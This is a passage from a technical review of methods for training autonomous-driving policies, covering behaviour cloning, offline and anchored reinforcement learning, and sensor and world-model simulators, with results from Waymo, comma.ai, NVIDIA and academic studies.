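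The quadratic bound is a worst case, and later theory shows that error can grow more slowly under some conditions and faster under others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that error grows at most linearly if the clone uses the standard logarithmic loss, applies the same network at every step and can represent the expert exactly, and if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers do not meet the last condition. For experts who vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though it disappears if wrong actions are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) showed that when actions vary continuously, as steering does, a simple clone's error can grow exponentially with time, even if the expert drives smoothly and the vehicle is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory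 Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that include some deliberate exploration.

Clones drift much more in some studies than in others. Lu's clone crashed or left the road in 3.64% of ten-second segments from San Francisco. The clone that Harmel, Paras and colleagues trained for the same city in *Scaling Is All You Need* (2023) failed in 19.85%. Their definition of leaving the route was stricter, but that cannot explain the whole gap, since the collision rate alone was 10.32%.

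### Learning from recordings alone

Offline RL tries to do better than the recorded drivers without any new driving. An engineer attaches a reward to each recorded step, and a network learns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions after that. It learns by moving each estimate towards

r + g·max Q(s′, a′),

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q.

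The maximum in the formula causes errors when an action is rare in the data. At an unprotected left turn, people wait or take long gaps, and they hardly ever force their way through a two-second gap. The network's value for forcing it is therefore a guess, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. In ordinary RL, the policy would try the manoeuvre, crash and lower its estimate. Offline, nothing corrects the error, and the formula passes it back into the value of every situation that leads up to the turn.

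Lu and colleagues mention two methods that counter this by combining RL with imitation. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss. A common version is

α·[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)],

where the sum runs over all available actions and α sets the strength. The penalty is small only when the logged action has by far the highest value. Suppose the network gives waiting, which the human chose, a value of 0.45, and gives forcing the gap 1.0, although its true value is −3. The penalty pushes forcing down and waiting up, each with a strength of 0.63α. Recorded outcomes pull waiting back towards 0.45. No recorded outcome pulls forcing back up, so it falls until waiting becomes the better choice. TD3+BC, from 2021, is simpler. It rewards the policy for high Q values and charges it for the squared distance between its action and the recorded one.

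Neither method can distinguish actions missing from the logs because they are dangerous from good ones missing because no driver needed them. Swerving onto an empty hard shoulder to avoid a wrong-way driver is probably absent from the logs, so CQL lowers its estimated value as it would for a dangerous action. An offline policy can still improve on its data by combining the best parts of different drives, but it has to stay close to what people did, which may not be enough in an emergency.

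### Judging a new policy by old drives

It would be very useful to estimate from the logs how a new policy would drive before anyone puts it on the road. Off-policy evaluation attempts this with importance weighting. It multiplies the return of each recorded drive by the product, over all steps, of

π(a|s) / μ(a|s),

where π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action and μ is the human driver's. Drives that the new policy would be more likely to produce count for more. On average the estimate is exactly right, as long as people sometimes take every action that the new policy might take.

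The average hides a severe problem with long drives. Suppose that every tenth of a second there are two reasonable actions, and that people choose evenly between them while the new policy splits 60 to 40. Each step contributes a ratio of 1.2 or 0.8, so the policy barely differs from the human drivers. Here is what happens to the product:

| Length of drive | Steps | Weight of a typical drive | Recorded drives worth one drive by the new policy |
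|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.13 | 51 |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 0.002 | 129,000 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.000005 | 17 billion |

In a typical drive here, both actions occur equally often. The weight of such a drive shrinks towards zero while the average weight stays at 1, so a few rare drives with very large weights determine the estimate. If none of them contains a crash, the new policy looks safe.

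Capping the importance weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. PPO avoids this problem because it uses the ratio for one action at a time and limits its effect on each update. Off-policy evaluation of a whole journey multiplies the ratios across every step. It also requires the probability of each action under the human driver's policy, which engineers can only estimate. They therefore have to run a new policy, in a simulator or on a road, to find out how it drives for twenty minutes.

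### Imitation with a penalty for crashing

Lu and colleagues let their policy drive in a simulator built from the logs. It maximised

expected return + λ·(average of log π(a|s) over the recordings).

The return comes from the policy's own simulated driving, the second term is behaviour cloning, and λ sets the balance between them. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover, but once it drifts into situations they don't cover, nearly all the guidance comes from the return.

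The reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. It is −1 per step when the car touches another vehicle and −2 when the car is a metre off the road. The reward doesn't cover progress, comfort or traffic rules, which the policy has to learn from imitation. Waymo calls the method BC-SAC, after the RL algorithm it uses, soft actor-critic (SAC).

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A classifier estimated how likely one of Waymo's existing planners was to crash or nearly crash in each segment. Policies generally did best when trained on the 10% of segments with the highest estimated risk, and the table compares four policies trained this way. MGAIL is an imitation method that, unlike behaviour cloning, trains in closed loop.

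| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (RL only) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than RL alone. On the full set, it failed slightly more often than MGAIL. It also covered less ground than either imitation method, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made the car cover much more ground without a major loss of safety, though none of these tests involved a real vehicle.

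A year later, Harmel and colleagues applied the same idea at a larger scale. Their network first learned to imitate up to 6,000 hours of human driving in San Francisco, then trained with PPO for 2.5 billion steps, or about 16 years of driving at five decisions a second. It failed in 0.88% of test segments. The paper reports a failure rate 64% lower than the previous best, which matches a comparison with MGAIL's 2.45%; against BC-SAC, the reduction would be 69%. The two teams used separate private datasets, although Harmel's team followed Waymo's selection procedure.

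The most useful evidence for this view comes from an experiment that skipped the cloning stage. Without cloning, the policy still failed in about 2% of segments after all 2.5 billion steps, a level the pretrained version had reached after 0.5 billion. Starting from human driving saved most of the training and led to a safer policy. More data also helped, and the largest network beat the medium one only when trained on all 6,000 hours of driving.

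But the finished policy covered 21% more distance than the human drivers had in the same segments, so RL had somewhat changed the driving it learned from cloning. Harmel's team did not constrain the policy to stay close to the cloned one during RL, but recommended that future work do so. They also tested the policy only in simulation.

*SPACeR* describes two successors from 2025 that apply RL after imitation to simulated traffic. Chen and colleagues used this approach to make the traffic more realistic and easier to control. Tian and Goel took their training signal from preferences implicit in the demonstrations, which avoids paying people to rate the results.

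### Self-play with a human anchor

Other recent work reverses the order. The policy learns to drive by self-play, and a second network trained on human driving, called the anchor, keeps it from developing strange habits. The link between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a)·log[τ(a)/π(a)],

where τ is the anchor and π the policy. Suppose that the anchor waits at a junction 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time. A policy that splits evenly has a divergence of 0.19. A policy that waits only 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.19, so abandoning something that people usually do is expensive.

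When two cars reach a junction together, the reward does not favour either convention for who goes first, so even a weak pull towards human behaviour should select the one in the highway code. This may be why anchored self-play seems to need so little human data. The policy can learn to avoid crashes from its own experience and needs human data mainly to choose among solutions that are about equally good.

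SPACeR, which researchers at Applied Intuition developed in 2025, uses a large anchor trained on Waymo's public data. The anchor is a token model, which predicts short pieces of movement much as a language model predicts words. SPACeR rewards the policy for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability. It also penalises the KL divergence between the two networks, with their roles swapped so that the penalty falls mainly on actions people rarely take. The policy has about 65,000 parameters and trained on 10,000 scenes for a billion steps.

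In Waymo's realism contest, SPACeR scored 0.741. Self-play without an anchor scored 0.710, and the best imitation model, which is about 50 times larger and ten times slower, scored 0.766. Nearly all the gain came from the KL penalty. Rewarding likely actions without the penalty did not improve realism, because the policy converged on the most common action and lost the variety of human driving. Even with a weak anchor that scored only 0.64, the policy reached 0.73.

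The contest has its own flaws. For example, a car loses points if it drives straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park. SPACeR was tested only in simulation, and its immediate aim was better traffic for testing other planners.

If a weak anchor is enough, a small amount of data may be enough to train it. Cornelisse and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training anchors on between ten minutes and 30 hours of Waymo recordings. They then trained each policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The table compares these policies with SMART, a token model trained by imitation and then fine-tuned in closed loop.

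| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | Left the road, replayed traffic | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
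| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of human driving, only 200 of Waymo's nine-second scenes, cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. Only 2.0% of them changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 23.3% of collisions without the anchor. The anchored policy also drove less hastily, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, against 3.8 without the anchor. The team's videos show it keeping a greater distance and yielding at junctions.

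There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The anchored policy left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes it completed without failure hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%). The policy without an anchor is a weak baseline, since it had none of the reward terms and randomisation that Gigaflow uses to get careful driving. And the 30 minutes cover only the demonstrations, while Waymo's recordings also supplied the maps, starting positions and goals for self-play, so the method still depends on a much larger collection of logs.

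Cornelisse and her co-authors did not test on a vehicle, and they call transfer to the road an open question.

### A new city with only a map

In its strongest form, the case for logs is that a policy needs recordings from the roads where it will drive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) challenges that claim with a method called NOMAD. In the paper, a policy cloned from human driving in Boston reached its goal in 42% of scenes when moved to Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

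NOMAD then gave the clone a map of Singapore, speed limits and rough traffic density, but no local driving data. A simple program placed cars and goals on the map, and the policy trained by self-play for a billion steps while being kept close to the Boston clone. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version the team chose, and its realism score from 0.68 to about 0.76. A clone trained on 3,200 scenes from Singapore had a success rate of only 55%.

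Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The same practice on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore, so most of the benefit depended on the local map. A policy trained by self-play on Singapore's map without the Boston anchor reached almost every goal but drove less like a person. Adding human driving data from Singapore to the full method improved the results only modestly.

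So a policy may be able to learn driving behaviour in one city and the street layout of another from a map. But in the main test, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles in simulated Singapore. The success rate shows that the copies can drive there among themselves, and only the realism score compares them with Singaporean drivers. Wang's team says that a map cannot fully capture local driving culture. The team tested the policy only in a simulator that moves cars directly to their next position without modelling their dynamics, and does not claim that the policy is ready for deployment.

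### The crashes that nobody recorded

At the average American collision rate, the 6,000 hours of logged driving that Harmel's team used would contain less than half a crash. RL in a simulator built from logs partly makes up for this, because the policy can crash at an ordinary recorded junction by turning too early, then try the same junction again. But once a policy is good, few of the recorded scenes are still difficult for it. After their policy's failure rate had fallen below 1%, Harmel and colleagues estimated that only about 60 of the 6,000 hours could still make it safer. They suggest collecting far more data and training on difficult scenes more often.

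Training only on the hardest scenes works less well than training on a broader set. When Lu's team used the hardest 1% of its recordings instead of the hardest 10%, the clone's failure rate on equally hard test scenes rose from 5.79% to 7.66%, and BC-SAC's rose from 2.59% to 3.61%. Both apparently needed more ordinary driving in their training data to learn what people normally do.

A policy trained on short recordings can also learn to exploit their endings. Harmel's policy could at first observe the time remaining in each scene, and it learned to steer into danger just before the end because the scene would finish before the crash. The team fixed this by withholding the remaining time from the part of the network that chooses actions.

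Anchoring does not remove the shortage of difficult scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues' anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 hardest interactive scenes they could find, compared with about 0.7% of ordinary scenes.

### Traffic that cannot brake

In log replay, a policy can crash because it is more cautious than the recorded driver. Suppose the driver turned left after three seconds, and the car behind moved up after four. If the policy waits five seconds, the car behind still moves up after four and hits it.

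Lu's team examined 40 of BC-SAC's failures and found that in 15 of them, a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car because the policy's car had departed from the recording. The same was true of 6 in 40 failures for MGAIL, which stays closer to human timing. Log replay therefore makes BC-SAC look more dangerous than it is. It also distorts training, because the policy loses reward for driving more carefully than the human did. Lu and colleagues kept their segments to ten seconds and relied on imitation to hold the policy near the recorded path, where the replay remains realistic, but this works best when the human driving needs little correction.

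When Harmel's team made the simulated traffic react by simple rules, the policy exploited those rules and ended up worse, much as Fu's policy had exploited the braking of IDM cars. The team went back to replay and hoped that more data would compensate.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured the effect of training against replay. A policy trained only against recorded traffic, which doesn't respond to what the policy does, caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, a lower rate than any policy in their main comparison. When copies of it drove all the cars, so that the cars responded to one another, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Anchored self-play with 30 minutes of data had a rate of 0.2% in the same test.

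Anchored self-play is the most promising answer so far, because the other cars react and still behave somewhat like people. SPACeR tested 38 planners in traffic driven by its own policies, and found that their scores agreed less with log replay than scores from traffic driven by an imitation model did. The paper interprets this as a sign of more realistic reactions, but the traffic could also be reacting in the wrong way. Agreement with replay cannot show which explanation is right, because replayed cars do not react at all. That would require comparing the traffic with human drivers who are free to respond.

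## The case for simulating what the sensors see

Abstract simulators give the policy exact positions, but on the road the policy has only camera images and lidar returns, or a perception system's estimates based on them. Developers can add random errors to the positions during training, but advocates of sensor simulation object that random errors leave out the mistakes most likely to cause a crash.

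Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second misses an oncoming motorcycle in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it for a full second would be one in ten billion. But if the detector misses the motorcycle because the low sun is behind it, it will probably miss it in the next nine frames too. A simulator that deletes objects at random in each frame prepares the policy for brief misses but almost never produces one that lasts a full second.

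Sensing errors also depend on what the policy does. At the unprotected left turn, the car's sensors see less past the waiting van if it stops well back than if it creeps forward. A policy can learn that creeping forward half a metre is worthwhile only if the simulator renders the view from there. Pictura renders this view with coloured boxes, which are enough to represent the hidden motorcycle but not glare, rain on the lens or a shadow that looks like a kerb. On this view, the simulator should produce realistic sensor data, and the policy's actions should change the data it receives next.

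By 2020, two teams had shown that a policy trained with simulated images could steer a full-size car, though their policies did little else.

### From CARLA to a real steering wheel

Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues from deepsense.ai, Volkswagen and several Polish research institutions trained policies in CARLA with PPO and tested them on a passenger car (*Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, 2019). The policy received a small image from one front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It also received a copy of the image in which a segmentation network had labelled each pixel as road, road marking or anything else. Only the segmentation network learned from real images.

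Segmentation removes much of the difference between the simulator and the world, because it labels both CARLA's asphalt and real asphalt as "road" even though they look different. To reduce the effect of the remaining differences, the team randomised the images. The policy trained in ten kinds of weather and at two levels of graphics quality, and the software blurred, brightened, added noise to or partly blanked out the images. Because the policy could not rely on any particular look, it had to steer by features that survive all these changes, such as the edge of the road.

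The rest of the problem was simple. A conventional controller held the speed constant, so the policy only steered. The policy was rewarded for following a reference path, and an episode failed if the car strayed more than five metres from the path or hit something. The simulated streets contained no moving cars or pedestrians. Each policy trained on the equivalent of about 115 days of driving.

The team tested ten versions of the policy in more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 km/h, on nine real routes totalling about 2.5 km. It scored each version by the share of the distance driven without the safety driver. The team reported that the basic version did very well. The version with the least image randomisation was the worst of the ten, even though a similar reduction had made training in the simulator faster and easier. A version that received only the segmented picture drove slightly worse than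 the basic one, so the picture's three labels evidently preserve most of the information needed for steering.

Randomising the car's response was less successful. Two versions trained with random steering gains, delays and target speeds drove poorly on the real car. The Tartu policies, by contrast, had failed in CARLA without varied steering, possibly because Osiński's team had already measured the real car's maximum steering angle and steering delay and set CARLA to match them, which left less for randomisation to fix. The team suspects that its random ranges were a poor match for the real car, or that the version with a memory overfitted.

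Two smaller failures, both caused by the simulated maps, are more instructive. The first maps the team used had only double lines on the road, and policies trained on them ignored single lines in real footage. On another map, the checkpoints that defined the route were too far apart, so the straight line between two of them crossed a kerb on a bend. The policy was rewarded for following that line, and the team discovered the mistake only when the car drove over the kerb on the real road. More realistic images would not have prevented this, because the policy did on the road what it had learned to do in simulation.

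The results are hard to generalize beyond these routes, about half of which the team had copied in CARLA for training. The policy had never encountered a moving vehicle, so the safety driver had to handle traffic. Simulator scores also poorly predicted which of the better policies would drive well on the road.

### New views from an old drive

*Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020) describes VISTA, a simulator that uses video recorded by a human driver on a real road instead of a game engine. When the policy steers differently from the human, VISTA calculates how far apart the two cars are. It then takes the nearest recorded frame, estimates the depth at every pixel, and redraws the scene from the policy's position. The recording camera has a very wide view and the policy receives only part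 of it, which leaves spare picture at the sides for when the car turns.

VISTA can move the car up to 1.5 metres from the recorded path and turn it by up to 15 degrees. A car usually has less than a metre of free space in its lane, so VISTA can train the policy on drifts out of the lane that the human driver never made. This addresses the weakness of behaviour cloning, which learns from recordings that contain hardly any recoveries.

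The policy earns 1 point for every step, and the episode ends when the car is a metre from the middle of the lane. The return therefore measures how far the car drives before leaving its lane, much as in Wayve's experiment on a real road. Training does not use the human driver's steering. It stopped once the policy could drive 10 simulated kilometres without failing, which took about 1.5 million iterations.

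The MIT team then tested the policy in a Toyota Prius on more than 3 km of rural roads that were not in the training data. These roads had no clear lane markings, and in places vegetation grew through cracks in the surface. The policy steered while the car travelled at a constant 20 km/h. Over more than 10 km of tests, the safety driver never had to intervene.

The CARLA policies did much worse than the VISTA policy. Those trained only on ordinary CARLA images failed to transfer at all. One trained with randomised weather, sun and colours needed an intervention every 220 metres. Another, trained on a mixture of real and simulated images but with steering examples only from CARLA, needed one every 700 metres. The best alternative to VISTA was a policy cloned from real driving images, with extra side views to teach recovery. When the car started off-centre or at an angle, the VISTA policy returned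 it to the middle of the lane within five seconds more than twice as often as the cloned policy did.

Ten kilometres without an intervention is a short record, and by a standard statistical rule the true rate could be as high as about one every 3.3 km. But at the CARLA policies' rate of one every 700 metres, the same distance would have produced about 14 interventions, so VISTA's advantage is surely real. Its cause is less certain because the policies differed in training method as well as in the images they learned from. The CARLA policies learned by copying steering commands, while VISTA's learned by RL. Testing a policy trained by RL in CARLA, like Osiński's, would have helped separate the two effects.

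VISTA taught only lane-keeping. Other cars appeared in its images only as the camera had recorded them, and they could not react. The team left moving obstacles and more complex manoeuvres to later work.

### Why a rebuilt street gets worse away from the recording

Reprojection redraws a recorded frame from a new position. The American company comma.ai has trained driving policies with it, and Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe its faults in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. The camera never recorded what was behind a parked van, so the simulator has to fill it in. Errors in the estimated distances distort the picture. Reflections and headlights stay where they were instead of shifting with the viewpoint, which is especially noticeable at night. These faults all grow as the car moves away from the recorded path, and comma.ai usually limits the shift to less than 4 metres.

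A policy can exploit these faults, a behavior Goff and colleagues call cheating. The smears in the picture depend on how far the car has strayed from the human's path and in which direction. The policy can learn to steer back by using the smears, and score very well in training without learning to find the lane. A real camera produces no such smears, so the policy loses this signal on the road.

Newer simulators rebuild the scene in 3D from many images. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. The software adjusts the position, shape and colour of the blobs until they match the recorded images, and can then draw the scene from other viewpoints. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) models the street and each vehicle separately, so that it can move the vehicles to new places.

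This solves some of the problems of reprojection. Several cameras may have captured the pavement behind the van at different moments, and movable vehicles can respond to the policy's car. But the blobs are only reliable where the recorded images constrain them. Tian's team discards scenes that it cannot redraw well enough, and shifts the car by at most 2 metres sideways and 20 metres along the road. It chose these limits mainly to keep the driving plausible, but the sideways limit is still only half a metre more than VISTA allowed in 2020. A policy learning to swerve across two lanes would need images from outside that range.

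### One round of reinforcement learning in AlpaSim

AlpaSim is NVIDIA's simulator for this kind of work, and AlpaGym connects it to RL. Together they can train Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter network that has already learned from recordings in open loop. The scenes are reconstructions of real drives from NVIDIA's open driving dataset. Each is about 1.5 gigabytes and the full set is about 1.5 terabytes, so there are roughly a thousand scenes.

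A round begins with a rollout, in which AlpaSim renders what the cameras would see, the network outputs a driving action, and AlpaSim moves the car and renders the next view. At the end of the episode, AlpaGym computes the reward from measurements such as progress and collisions, using weights the engineer has chosen.

Then the network's weights change. By default AlpaGym uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO usually relies on a critic to estimate the average return. GRPO does without one by running the policy several times from the same starting point and comparing the results with each other. In the standard version, the advantage of rollout i is

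Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where Rᵢ is the rollout's total reward. The method suits a simulator, which can restart the same junction six times with the same traffic.

NVIDIA's sample reward gives +1 for progress and −10 for a collision. This example assumes that a complete left turn earns the full point, and it ignores the smaller terms. Six rollouts start at the same junction. Four complete the turn, one stops halfway and earns 0.5, and one crashes halfway and ends with −9.5. The average reward is −0.83 and the standard deviation is 3.88. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.47 for each complete turn, 0.34 for the half-finished one, and −2.23 for the crash. The policy learns to avoid the crash, but it gets nearly as much credit for stopping halfway as for finishing the turn.

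Now suppose that none of the six attempts ends in a crash. Five complete the turn and one stops halfway. The rewards are much closer together, so the standard deviation falls to 0.19, and the half-finished turn gets −2.24, about the same as the crash did. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the difference between a crash and a delay. If one attempt in a hundred ends in a crash, 94% of groups of six contain no crash. In those groups, the update discourages hesitation as strongly as it discourages crashing in the other 6%. A larger penalty for collisions would barely change this, because the formula rescales whatever range of rewards a group contains. Engineers can instead choose scenes in which crashes are more common, use larger groups or leave out the division.

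AlpaGym simulates and trains at the same time on different processors, so some rollouts come from a slightly older version of the network. NVIDIA advises engineers to monitor the gap between that version and the current one, along with the average reward and the failure rates. When training ends, AlpaGym saves the network in a format that AlpaSim's driver cannot load. The engineer converts the file, runs the network on one representative scene to check that everything is connected, and then tests it on scenes kept out of training.

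NVIDIA says the main outputs of this recipe are rollout records and signals that confirm the training loop works. The company does not present them as evidence that the trained policy drives better on a road.

### Adding rendered scenes to real ones

Tian and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Hong Kong and the carmaker Xiaomi measured how much rebuilt scenes add to real recordings. They began with about 100,000 recorded scenes. In each, they moved the car to a place where the human had not driven, such as the edge of the lane or close behind another vehicle. Other cars reacted according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The team compared two ways to get an example of good driving from the new position. One was to search the recordings for a human manoeuvre that would bring the car back to the recorded path. The other was to use a rule-based planner with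 access to everyone's exact position.

The team trained several planners on a mixture of real and rendered scenes. LTF predicts a single path, DiffusionDrive can represent several possible paths, and GTRS-Dense rates a fixed list of paths and picks the best. The table gives the planners' scores on two tests. Each score is out of 100 and combines safety, progress, lane-keeping and comfort.

| Planner | Difficult scenes, real data only | Difficult scenes, mixed data | Broad test, real data only | Broad test, mixed data |
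|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller network | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger network | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

Every planner improved, by up to 8.6 points on the difficult scenes and up to 2.9 on the broad test. Another table in the paper lists 45.9 rather than 46.9 for what appears to be the same planner, which would reduce the largest gain to 7.6. The improvement came entirely from reusing old recordings.

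The difficult test favours this method, however. Its first stage uses real images, and its second uses images rendered by Gaussian splatting, the technique that produced the extra training data. The gains were 0.8 to 5.3 points in the first stage and 5.6 to 7.6 in the second. The second stage also puts the car in unusual positions, which the rendered data was meant to prepare it for, so the larger gain could reflect better recovery from those positions, familiarity with rendered images or both. The improvement on the broad test is smaller but more convincing, because that test uses only real scenes.

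Examples from the rule-based planner were generally more useful than human-like recoveries, which all led back to the same recorded paths. Adding too many human-like examples could lower performance, and the team suspects that visual faults had begun to dominate. Reactive traffic also helped. The smaller GTRS-Dense network scored 44.4 with 120,000 scenes in which other cars reacted, compared with 43.7 with 141,000 scenes in which they did not.

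GTRS-Dense can also learn from a reward, by predicting how each path on its list would score. With rendered scenes, the reward alone worked about as well as the reward plus examples of human driving. Removing those examples made the planner worse when it trained only on real scenes, by 3.1 points for the larger network. In that case, human driving seems to have been necessary to stabilise the training, much as cloning was for the RL policy Harmel's team trained.

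Tian's method is not closed-loop RL, because the team produced every scene in advance and the planner's choices during training never changed the next image. A planner can learn from these scenes how to recover from a bad position, but not which of its own actions lead to one. None of the tests involved a real vehicle.

### Video that responds to the steering wheel

A generative world model produces the pictures with a neural network, without rebuilding a particular street. The network trains on driving videos to predict the next frame from the previous frames and the car's movement. In principle, it can show any scene, including what was behind the van and how another driver reacts when the policy cuts in. But it learns only which frames tend to follow which and has no explicit laws of motion, so it may produce convincing video of something that could not happen.

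Goff and colleagues turned to such a model to escape the limits of reprojection. Their main version has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours of driving, at five small frames a second. Each new frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small faults can accumulate as a clone's steering errors do. The team taught the model to continue from imperfect frames by adding noise to the earlier frames in 30% of the training examples, a step they considered essential.

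The researchers also tested whether the video matched the steering commands. They commanded a smooth sideways shift of half a metre over 25 frames and used a separate network to measure how far the car in the video had moved. On average over 1,500 runs, it moved in the right direction but not the full distance. Such video shows a policy less sideways movement than its steering should have caused, so a policy trained on it could learn to correct by the wrong amount. Neither simulator is better in every respect, since reprojection gets this geometry roughly right and the world model does the same for the hidden pavement.

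comma.ai's model has another unusual property. It receives a second of video from later in the recording as well as from the past, and has to produce frames that lead from one to the other. If the later frames show the car in the next lane, the model makes it change lanes. In one of the published examples, it turns a traffic light green so that the scene can end as the recording did. This is useful for demonstrating recoveries, since every video leads back to good driving. It would be a poor way to learn the consequences of running a red light.

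### A learned simulator without reinforcement learning

comma.ai uses the world model to train a driver-assistance policy, and it does so by imitation. The policy drives inside the simulator and reaches situations of its own making. In each of them, a part of the world model called the plan model predicts a path from the car's current position to the human's later one. The plan model knows the recorded future, so even from a bad position it can show a way back. The policy learns to reproduce that path from camera images alone, without knowing the future. This resembles DAgger, with a neural network as the expert. The policy's targets are human-like paths, and it does not learn by maximising a reward.

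The method models vehicle dynamics more carefully than much of the work on abstract simulators. A separate vehicle model converts steering commands into movement and adds random variation to account for delayed steering, wind and other effects. Because the world model receives the resulting positions rather than the commands, engineers can change the simulated car without retraining the video network.

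The company says its policies learned to keep their lane and change lanes without hand-written driving rules, and that it has deployed them in a real driver-assistance system. It believes this is the first time anyone has used a world model to train a deployed policy on its own simulated driving. If so, the most direct route so far from a learned simulator to real cars has used imitation learning, in a product that assists a human driver. This result supports simulating sensor data more than it supports RL.

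Policies can also train with RL inside a world model. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a policy trained with PPO on 100,000 imagined episodes of three seconds each, about 83 hours of driving. Short episodes leave little time for errors in the video to accumulate, but waiting for a safe gap at a left turn may take much longer. The researchers then refined the policy with GRPO, using groups of six closed-loop runs in CARLA. Their real-world deployment used a Scout, a small guided vehicle rather than a car.

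### Turning the picture into a map

Engineers can convert simulated and real images into the same simple format and train the policy on that, instead of making simulated images look real. Osiński's segmentation did part of this. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested the result on a full-size Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin.

Their software labels the pixels of a single front camera image and projects them onto a flat road surface to make a top-down map of the 20 by 20 metres around the vehicle. The map has 14 layers, including road, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. The team first trained the policy in CARLA for a million steps on perfect maps, then for another 500,000 on maps the software made from CARLA's camera images. Training had been unstable when they introduced the new maps and the new form of control together.

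The policy's actions are also independent of the vehicle. The policy outputs how tightly to turn and how fast to go, and a conventional controller works out the steering and pedals. For a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the shorter car in CARLA has to turn its front wheels by 8.2 degrees and the van by 10.4. A policy trained in CARLA to command the wheels directly would therefore turn the van too little. With this design, an engineer only has to enter the new wheelbase. Calibrating the van took about half an hour and needed no driving data.

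The team ran two policies, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL, 20 times in each of three situations. During training, a vision-language model, which relates images to text, supplied part of the reward for both policies. DriveVLM-RL's reward also used a second model to describe hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. These models were far too slow to drive the van and took no part in controlling it.

| Situation | DriveVLM-RL, successes out of 20 | VLM-RL, successes out of 20 |
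|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stopping at a stop sign, sometimes with pedestrians near the crossing | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to take over from VLM-RL 16 times and from DriveVLM-RL four times. The difference in car-following could be chance, but the other two differences are too large to be. Both policies used the same maps and controller, so the comparison shows that the reward mattered. We can't tell how much the maps contributed, because no policy drove the van without them.

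All the drives took place on one day, on two roads, with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a prerecorded route. According to the published pseudocode, a separate safety layer could also brake for nearby obstacles, so it may have caused some of the stops. VLM-RL had the same safety layer and still failed, so the policies did make a difference. When the team replayed recorded images of the stop-sign scene to DriveVLM-RL, the policy reduced its desired speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h on the frames with a hazard. The researchers regard this replay as a check that the policy responds at all.

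The maps are rough. In CARLA, the software marked 51% of the area as road when only 31% was, and its layers for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights hardly overlapped with the correct ones. On the van, though, the road layer changed little from one frame to the next. Huang and colleagues think the policy could adapt because the errors were steady.

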